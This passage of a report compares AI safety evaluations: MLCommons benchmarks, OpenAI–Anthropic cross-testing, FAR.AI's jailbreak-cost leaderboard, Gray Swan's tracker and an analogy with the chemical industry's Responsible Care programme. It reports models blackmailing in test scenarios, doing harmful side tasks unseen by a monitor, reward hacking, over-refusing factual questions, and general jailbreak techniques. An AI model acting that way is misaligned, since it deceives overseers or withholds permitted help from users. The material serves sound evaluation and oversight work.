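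Both Mistral models moved up a grade when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. Part of the difference between two firms' grades may therefore come from whether MLCommons tested a bare model or a whole product. MLCommons later listed the two groups separately in its results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that readers can't directly compare the groups, because they contain different models tested under different conditions.

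These grades are little help to a buyer in late 2026, because developers replace models much faster than grades for named models have appeared. MLCommons added more models in May 2025, but even the 2026 AI Index highlights grades for Claude 3.5, Gemma 2 and Phi 4.

### Under attack

MLCommons has also built a jailbreak benchmark, now at draft version 0.5. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, it measures a system on the ordinary test, then applies a fixed set of attacks, such as role-play, misdirection and encoded text. The "resilience gap" is the percentage of safe answers before the attacks minus the percentage after them.

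MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models scored as well on safety under attack as it did under ordinary conditions. Because grades are coarser than scores, four models still kept their grade, while 29 fell by one grade and six fell by two. No model was graded above Good under attack.

The gap can mislead readers who see it alone. A chatbot that falls from 94% safe answers to 80% under attack has a gap of 14 points, and one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5. The second looks more resilient but gives many more unsafe answers both before and during the attack.

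Using the same attacks on every model may not compare them fairly either. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the testing firm PRISM Eval found that attack techniques effective on one system were often less effective on another. When it adapted its prompts to the target, their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A model might therefore do well on a fixed list because the list leaves out the attacks it is weak against. Giving every model the same amount of adaptive effort would be fairer but harder to standardise.

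MLCommons doesn't name the 39 systems, because its policy is to keep draft results anonymous. Researchers can learn from the results that safety under attack is a general problem, but customers can't use them to choose a supplier.

### A kit is not a test

A firm can find faults in its own model by downloading the benchmark's software, requesting the practice prompts and running the test as often as it likes. But it must use a different judge, because the official judging panel is secret, and it can choose the settings and report the best of many runs. Two firms' scores from such tests would therefore not be comparable, even though both used the same software and prompts.

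Singapore's Veritas toolkit has a more severe version of the same weakness. The Monetary Authority of Singapore developed it with a consortium of financial firms, and banks use it to check whether their AI models treat groups of customers fairly. Each bank picks the fairness measure that suits its case. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, and the bank lends only to those 140 people. The bank is perfectly fair if the measure is whether good borrowers of both sexes get loans, but it has a gap of 20 percentage points if the measure is whether both sexes get loans at the same rate. Two banks could therefore run the same software on the same decisions and report opposite results. Letting each bank choose is reasonable because the right measure depends on what the loan is for, but it prevents comparison between banks.

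AILuminate's official test avoids this by using the same prompts, judge and formula for every firm's models. This comes close to providing the shared judge that ESG ratings lack.

### The 2026 plans

In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a Global Assurance Program backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and others. The program will offer developers practice testing to help them tune a model before release, and official testing for verified results. MLCommons also plans a risk label for non-specialist buyers and versions of the benchmark for other regions, languages and industries. Official testing could solve the problem of outdated grades if many firms used it before each release.

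MLCommons is also working on tests for AI agents. At a 2025 summit with 34 organisations, MLCommons (2025) asked participants what evaluations they would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. A December 2025 draft grades agent systems by maturity. At the lowest level, R0, a system "may be capable of solving the task", and at R1 it must be correct in usual circumstances (MLCommons, 2025). MLCommons (2026) released version 0.1 for comment, but that text contains principles for building benchmarks, so it doesn't rank agents yet.

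### Everyday harms

AILuminate is much narrower than the risk assessments in system cards. Ghosh and colleagues write that they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm. The weapons category tests whether a chatbot refuses an unskilled user's request, not whether the model could help a determined group that got past its refusals. A model that OpenAI would class as High in biology might get a Very Good if it refused reliably, while a weak model that refused less reliably might get a Fair.

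A system can also pass because it is incompetent. In a pilot with images, MLCommons found that some open models were "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the dangerous request. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the judges look for a disclaimer and do not assess whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could recommend a harmful dose of a drug and pass that category's test if it also told the user to see a doctor.

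MLCommons acknowledges most of these limits. It says that an expert attacker would get far more unsafe answers, that the standard follows American cultural norms, and that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. These warnings will be harder to convey on a simple risk label.

### Errors in the judge

Ghosh and colleagues consider the automated panel the largest known source of error. A result's margin of error can span several grades. The random choice of prompts adds little error by comparison. With 12,000 independent prompts and a score near 15%, it would usually move the score by less than a percentage point.

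They are only partly right to argue that false alarms do limited damage to the grades because the panel makes the same mistakes on the reference system. As an invented example, suppose the panel catches every unsafe answer but also flags 5% of safe ones.

| | Reference | Careful system | Careless system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True unsafe rate | 4% | 1% | 16% |
| Measured score | 8.8% | 5.95% | 20.2% |
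| True ratio and grade | 1, Good | 0.25, Very Good | 4, Poor |
| Measured ratio and grade | 1, Good | 0.68, Good | 2.3, Fair |

The false alarms don't change the order of the systems, but they push both grades towards Good, which makes safe and unsafe products harder to tell apart. They also make an Excellent grade impossible, because even a flawless chatbot would score 5% here, fifty times the limit for that grade. No system in the first results got an Excellent, and false alarms may be part of the reason.

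MLCommons plans clearer instructions for its human annotators, more ratings per answer and better estimates of the panel's errors. Its members also worked with UL Research Institutes on a method for finding weaknesses in benchmarks. The method grew out of a list of problems in AILuminate's 2024 prototype, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). Because some of the same people worked on both the benchmark and the method, this work isn't an independent audit, but it does make the known faults public.

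### Training to the test

Because the official prompts are hidden, developers shouldn't be able to train their models on the exact questions. But the practice prompts come from the same suppliers and pool, so a developer could train a model to recognise their style. MLCommons (2025) said in its release on the May 2025 grades that no tested model had been given advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the judge. However, when MLCommons tests a model over the internet, the prompts pass through the developer's servers, and a dishonest firm could save them. The paper's appendix lists this as a known way for a benchmark to fail. Rotating in reserve prompts helps, because a model that had learned the old ones would do worse on the new ones.

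The scoring also ignores helpfulness, so a chatbot could score well by refusing every question, since it would give no unsafe answers. MLCommons discourages such tricks, and its rules forbid tuning a system to refuse selected topics from the hazard list. A firm that advertises a grade must sell the system that MLCommons tested, with the same safety features. MLCommons can publicly correct a firm that breaks the rules, restrict its use of the trademark or ban it permanently. It relies partly on firms' own declarations to find violations.

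### A reference that moves

MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, which will raise the standard for everyone. Suppose a chatbot scores 7% when the reference scores 15.4%. Its ratio is 0.45, which earns a grade of Very Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 4.5%, the same chatbot's ratio rises to 1.56 and its grade drops to Fair.

Grades from different versions therefore can't be compared without the underlying scores. Mistral Large with output moderation got a Good in the first English table but a Very Good in the later results that Stanford HAI describes. The higher grade could reflect a new reference, a new test run or a change in the system, and the grades alone don't show which. MLCommons requires firms to give the version number with any result and to call results from retired versions obsolete. It could also rerun a few old systems on each new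 version.

### Firms that opt out

The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems that qualified for inclusion but have no grade: xAI's Grok-3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. NVIDIA's case is the most awkward because its staff helped write the benchmark.

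This could become a form of free-riding, since a firm can help shape the test and use its practice prompts without publishing a grade. Opting out also biases the published results if firms withdraw because they expect poor grades, and practice testing gives them a good idea of what to expect. The February 2026 announcement includes no rule that a firm must publish an official result it dislikes.

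MLCommons publishes the names of firms that opt out, which at least gives buyers a reason to ask why. The list would be more informative if it distinguished between firms that refused testing and firms that asked for their results to be left out, because buyers would probably draw a different conclusion about a firm that withdrew after seeing its grade.

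## Two cross-firm tests: OpenAI with Anthropic, and FAR.AI on four developers

A developer that keeps its models out of a public benchmark may still let a rival test them. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed this in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. An outsider with an ordinary customer account can also test a developer's models without asking. The research non-profit FAR.AI did this in July 2026, when it ran one set of attacks on models from four developers.

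### Two firms, six models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published their findings on the same day in August (OpenAI, 2025; Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Both reports covered the same six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies have since replaced all six, so the results now matter mainly as evidence about the method.

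Each company tested the other's models through its public API, the interface outside programmers use. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. Access wasn't quite equal, because OpenAI could read the reasoning that Claude models wrote before answering, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that relied on a model's private reasoning.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
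| --- | --- | --- |
| Areas | Obeying the operator's instructions over a user's, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, evading oversight |
| Examples of scale | 60 forbidden requests in about 20 variations each; 13 scheming scenarios, 100 runs each | About 1,250 simulated conversations behind the misuse scores |
| Judge | Mostly automated graders, with manual review | Claude models, with manual review |
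| Known distortion | Many tests came from attacks on OpenAI's own models | Tools built for Claude; some scenarios built around Claude's known faults |

Most of these tests measured what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, so a buyer couldn't use them to learn which model could give more help with a biological weapon.

Still, two expert assessors examined the same models, which is rare in AI. They agreed on some points. OpenAI found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to jailbreak than the other four models, and Bowman and colleagues found the same two more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic's staff also judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models, a finding that deserves some weight because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest.

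Neither company wanted readers to rank the models by score. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Bowman and colleagues said they were not prioritising precise quantitative comparisons. Both gave as a reason that they had more access to, and experience with, their own models. In *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, the news site heise online also took the view that the two reports were not directly comparable, because each company had used its own procedures.

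### How a rival's test can mislead

The companies had good reason for these warnings. On one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff checked the errors by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader. In one example, a simulated landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed, but the grader failed Opus 4 for responding with lawful criteria for choosing tenants. The grader made such mistakes on every model, but more often on Claude models, so a reader who saw only the scores would have mistaken a difference in style for a difference in safety.

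The way a test was developed can also favour one side. OpenAI's red-teamers found some of their test conversations by probing particular models for weaknesses, then replayed the same messages to Claude. The Claude models did very well, but they may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the opposite problem, because its researchers had designed them around Claude's known faults. They also had to modify the scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, which then blackmailed in 9% and 1% of runs. Bowman and colleagues say these figures aren't directly comparable with the other models' results.

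Anthropic's tools put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In many tests Anthropic used a text-only set-up that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Such errors make a model look less competent, and therefore less dangerous in tests of harmful capabilities. In one such test, a model had to complete an ordinary task while carrying out a harmful one undetected by a monitoring model. Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to tools that discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps. Here the elicitation problem arose because the tester lacked experience with the model.

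Some differences were real but hard to turn into a ranking. When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 answered far more often, so it gave more correct answers and more false ones. On one of these tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Which model is safer depends on whether a false answer is worse for the user than no answer.

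### Talk of a second round

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had nearly agreed to repeat the exercise. UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through the API and promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would not have covered unreleased models, so the results would have come too late to influence release decisions.

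It was unclear whether the companies had signed anything, and neither commented. *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* (Mint) and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) both described the talks as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting. But neither company seems to have announced a second round since, and it probably hasn't happened.

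Ehsan suggests several obstacles to cross-testing. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent this. A rival's warning also creates a written record, which would help a victim's lawyers if the company released the model anyway and someone was harmed. Refusing cross-testing avoids that risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to advise against it, even though safety staff might welcome it.

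Even without these obstacles, cross-testing would be hard to extend to a whole consortium. If six firms each tested the other five, they would need to run 30 tests. Bowman and colleagues found the logistics demanding with only two firms, and expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers. OpenAI said more standardised testing tools would make another round easier.

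### The price of a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI, which didn't need the developers' agreement, attacked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 through their public APIs. FAR.AI started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. A computer combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

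They tried the attacks on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight goals per area and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 different goals and had to succeed on at least half.
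3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 goals in the area. FAR.AI called an attack a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54 goals.

FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak with its tools. If screening an attack costs $c$ on average and a share $p$ of attacks turn out to be universal, the expected cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c}{p}$$

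FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate each other. When no attack works, $p$ might still be slightly above zero. If 0.3% of attacks were universal, the chance of trying 1,000 at random and finding none would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. So 1,000 failures make it likely that $p$ is below 0.3%, and an upper limit on $p$ gives a minimum cost.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
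| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which also puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24. Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok, and nearly half of those on Gemini, were universal in at least one area.

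The dollar figures are less comparable than the counts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes the cost as API credits, which depend on what the developer charges. Suppose one attack in 100 works on each of two models, and screening an attack costs $1 on the first and $5 on the second. The first would cost $100 to break and the second $500, although their safeguards are equally weak. Price differences can't explain why hundreds of attacks worked on two models and none on the other two. Timm and colleagues say that estimating the cost in other ways changes the amounts but not the ranking.

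The researchers tested all four models under nearly identical conditions, though they ran Gemini about two weeks before the others. They also gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less time to reason in the first stage. This difference doesn't undermine the result, because it should have made those two models easier to break.

The automated judge was a bigger source of error. It used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to decide whether each attack had succeeded. When FAR.AI's staff marked 600 answers by hand, they found that the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack with a true success rate $t$ would just reach the 75% bar when

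$$0.764\,t + 0.023\,(1 - t) = 0.75$$

which gives a $t$ of about 98%. The test was therefore probably much stricter about what counts as a universal jailbreak than the 75% figure suggests, and FAR.AI may have missed many that work on, say, 85% of goals. The hand-marked sample included few successful attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the judge's error rate for those firms is uncertain. But it would have to be implausibly high to hide a Grok-sized problem.

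### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. A weak model that gives useless instructions could therefore fail as badly as a strong one that gives working instructions. The leaderboard compares safeguards, while a full risk assessment would also need to cover what an attacker could do after bypassing them.

The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more effective against strong safeguards. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, told The Cognitive Revolution that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Fable 5's clean result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding by Amazon's researchers, who bypassed its safeguards in June.

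FAR.AI used these attacks to build a "Minimal Standard" for safeguards, which requires a model to resist known attacks that other developers can already stop. A model that fails lacks protection available elsewhere in the industry, though a pass doesn't show that a model is secure. FAR.AI set this threshold without the Frontier Model Forum's members, who haven't agreed on a similar one.

The standard will be useful only if FAR.AI keeps changing the attacks. It gave the developers an unredacted version of its findings so they could fix the weaknesses. A developer could block the particular combinations it read about and do much better in the next round without making its model much harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks and add new models as they come out. Anthropic and OpenAI have already replaced Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

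### Three members and one outsider

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI was not a member as of January 2026. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's failed. Gemini was closer to Grok than to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its number of universal jailbreaks. Four developers are too few to show whether membership improves safeguards, but Google's result shows that membership doesn't guarantee a minimum standard.

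Gemini 3.1 Pro's age explains little about its result, although it was the oldest of the four models. In the same week, FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks in either, though their makers had just replaced them as flagships or were about to. Google could probably have learned about effective defences from other members under the Forum's information-sharing agreement, and according to Timm and colleagues the necessary methods were public anyway. But the Forum didn't require members to act on what they learned.

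An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, so one developer's weak safeguards reduce what everyone else's achieve. This is a more serious form of free-riding than skipping a fee. FAR.AI's results could push the weaker firms to improve, but they could also lead the stronger ones to relax their safeguards. The results supply part of the evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI would need to do so under a competitor clause, but they don't show how dangerous the rival's model is.

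### A second tracker

In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives results for two of them. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without really doing the task. The other measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page.

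| Developer | Reward hacking (lower is better) | Prompt injection within 15 attacks (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Not reported |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | Close behind Google |
| Google DeepMind | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon), 2.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | Not reported |
| Nvidia | Among the worst | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

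The ranking of developers is only partly consistent across tests. OpenAI and Anthropic did best against FAR.AI's jailbreaks and on reward hacking, where UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that their models took the top seven places. Google did poorly on both but had the two best results on prompt injection. This might be because the tests measure different things, or because they involved different Google models. One used Gemini 3.8 Flash and another used Gemini 4 Argon, and the press reports don't give either model's score on the other's test. A buyer shouldn't assume that a developer's result on one hazard, or for one model, applies to the rest.

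Small gaps in these results may not mean much either. The reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. A single scenario could account for the difference between OpenAI's 0.8% and Anthropic's 4.1%, but not for the difference between either score and Google's 62.8%.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it has ties to companies it ranks. It developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't show that the results are biased, and Nvidia's poor scores suggest that working with Gray Swan doesn't guarantee a good result. Still, OpenAI's first place would be more convincing if an assessor without such ties reproduced it.

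### Access on the developer's terms

FAR.AI could apply one method to four developers partly because it asked them for little access. Through a public API, an outsider can measure what a customer could get out of a model but can't switch off its filters, examine its training or test it before release. Outsiders also need some cooperation from developers to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell developers about jailbreaks.

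An assessor that wants more has to bargain for it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for assessors, says in its AEF-1 standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which is still less than that.

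AEF-1 asks assessors to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. This helps readers compare results, because they can see, for example, that one model passed after four days of testing and another after twenty. But disclosure doesn't give the first assessor more time. The standard is also voluntary, so a developer might turn away an assessor that insisted on it and choose a competitor willing to accept less.

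Governments have the same difficulty where they have no legal right to test. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute did test Anthropic's 5.2 models in November. An assessor with such intermittent access can't promise to run the same test on every release.

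Access can also compromise an assessor's independence. METR, which studies how well AI models complete long tasks on their own, takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access much like an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools.

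OpenAI announced its embedded programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme gives assessors much more than API access. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what they are studying. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

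These assessments may reveal far more about OpenAI than FAR.AI could learn from outside. But each assessor covers a different subject, and Anthropic has a different assessor, so the results won't show which company's models are riskier. METR is the most obvious candidate to connect the two programmes. Its web page, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, lists evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that it carried out with developers. If Anthropic gave METR the same access that OpenAI now does, METR could ask both companies the same questions and examine the same kinds of internal evidence.

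## Responsible Care: free-riding in the chemical industry's safety programme

Voluntary AI safety bodies are only a few years old, so it is hard to measure whether joining one changes what a firm does. The American chemical industry has a longer record. Its trade association launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Members graded their own progress in private, but the law required all chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could compare members' emissions with those of non-members.

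### A reputation in common

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls also found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could therefore do little on its own to repair its reputation.

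The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members signed up to ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to adopt these practices but set no specific results for them to achieve. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

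Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a hired consultant saw individual firms' results, and added them up for the membership as a whole. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently broke the codes, but it says it has never expelled any.

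The association gradually applied more pressure. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began giving the names of slow firms to a committee of its board. Some firms reportedly resigned rather than do more. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and publicly report its progress. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance, but planned to send the ranking only to members.

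### Five firms and a shared cost

Suppose five competing firms can each spend 10 on an honest risk assessment. Each honest assessment raises trust in the whole industry, which is worth 4 to every firm, including the one that paid. If $n$ firms do so, each of them nets $4n - 10$ and every other firm gets $4n$.

| Firms contributing | Each contributor nets | Each other firm nets |
| --- | --- | --- |
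| 5 | 10 | |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | | 0 |

If all five firms contribute, each nets 10. A firm that stops contributing saves 10 and loses only the 4 it gained from its own contribution, so it nets 16. The other four lose 4 each. Stopping leaves a firm 6 better off however many others contribute, so all five have a reason to stop. If they all do, each nets 0.

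Contributing pays once a firm faces a penalty for stopping, or a private reward for contributing, that is worth more than 6. If the firm expects the association to catch it only some of the time, the penalty has to be larger. With a chance $q$ of detection and a penalty $P$, contributing pays when

$$qP > 6$$

A firm with a one-in-five chance of detection would need to face a penalty above 30. In its early years, Responsible Care had little detection and little penalty, because the association saw only self-assessments and expelled nobody. King and Lenox add that antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

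Customers can provide a private reward for joining a voluntary programme. The American textile industry's environmental programme was optional, and about a third of the trade association's members took part. Nash reports that the participants tended to supply companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct.

Some firms will contribute even without a penalty or an outside reward. King and Lenox argue that a company as large as Du Pont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from joining regardless of what other firms do. In the example, a firm that gained 11 from its own contribution, instead of 4, would pay the 10 even if nobody else did.

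A smaller group can also hold together if its members fear the programme will collapse. Three contributors net 2 each, but if there were only two contributors, they would lose money. If each of the three believes its departure would end the programme, all three do better by staying, even though the two free-riders get 12 each. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a similar theory, in which a critical number of firms keep cutting pollution to preserve a programme's credibility.

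### Underpaying, staying out and joining for the badge

A member can free-ride by using the group's research, tests or warnings while contributing less than its share of the money, staff or data. An association can often detect this from its own accounts, and can respond by charging fees in proportion to sales.

A firm can also free-ride by never joining, since it still benefits if the programme makes the public trust all chemical companies more. Higher fees would make this worse by giving members a reason to leave. Compulsory membership would prevent it, but a voluntary body can't impose that.

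A third kind of free-rider joins to be seen as a member but doesn't change its practices. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen because it makes good and bad firms look alike. After an accident, a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. This protection is most valuable to the firms most likely to need it, so a programme that doesn't check performance may attract the worst performers.

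Joining for the badge does the most harm to a buyer comparing risk assessments, because a badge that hides poor practice gives the buyer false information. By contrast, underpaying leaves the group with less money for its work, and the buyer can see which firms have stayed outside.

### What the emissions register showed

Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports from individual plants for its Toxic Release Inventory, a register of the toxic chemicals they emit. A plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical. King and Lenox used the register to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care.

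To compare plants that emit different substances, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency response for each. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect that year from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

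The choice of weights was debatable. Weights from a newer database the agency was developing correlated at only 0.43 with the ones King and Lenox used. A third set, from Purdue University, differed even more, but switching to it didn't change the findings.

Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms. They also polluted more than other firms in their branch of the industry, and they worked in dirtier branches. After 1990, their performance relative to their branch improved more slowly than that of non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

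Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing public attention to firms that hadn't joined.

Firms choose whether to join, which can bias these comparisons. The programme will look worse than it is if firms that find pollution hard to cut join to get help, and better than it is if firms that already plan to cut pollution join to get credit. King and Lenox tried to correct for this by comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between members and non-members. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This method relies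 only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also see a problem with how King and Lenox estimated plant size. The estimates used the changes in output that plants reported, and plants could report the same change differently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

### Separating the programme from the firms that joined

To account for firms choosing whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying, which statisticians call instruments. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care. If Dow joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, though nothing had changed there. If such plants start to pollute more or less than similar plants whose owners didn't join, the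 programme is the likely cause. For firms with only one plant, the instruments included whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so this increase is equivalent to nearly four years of progress. The researchers suggest that some firms may have used membership as a substitute for cutting pollution.

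This result assumes that the New Jersey plant's troubles affected Louisiana only through membership. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana, the estimate would be wrong. Statistical tests found no sign of this problem, but they can't rule it out. Still, two studies with different methods found no evidence that members cut emissions faster than other firms, and that finding is more secure than the exact size of any increase.

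In a separate study of accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years, by contrast, the same two researchers estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. Another method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, estimated a reduction of 0.66 per 100. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

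The payoff example suggests one reason for the difference. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its staff, so the firm gets much of the benefit of preventing it. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people. A programme without penalties may still work where members mainly need to learn how to protect themselves. In AI, this could apply to protecting model weights from theft, but it is less likely to apply to publishing a test result that makes a firm's own model look dangerous.

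### What outsiders could check

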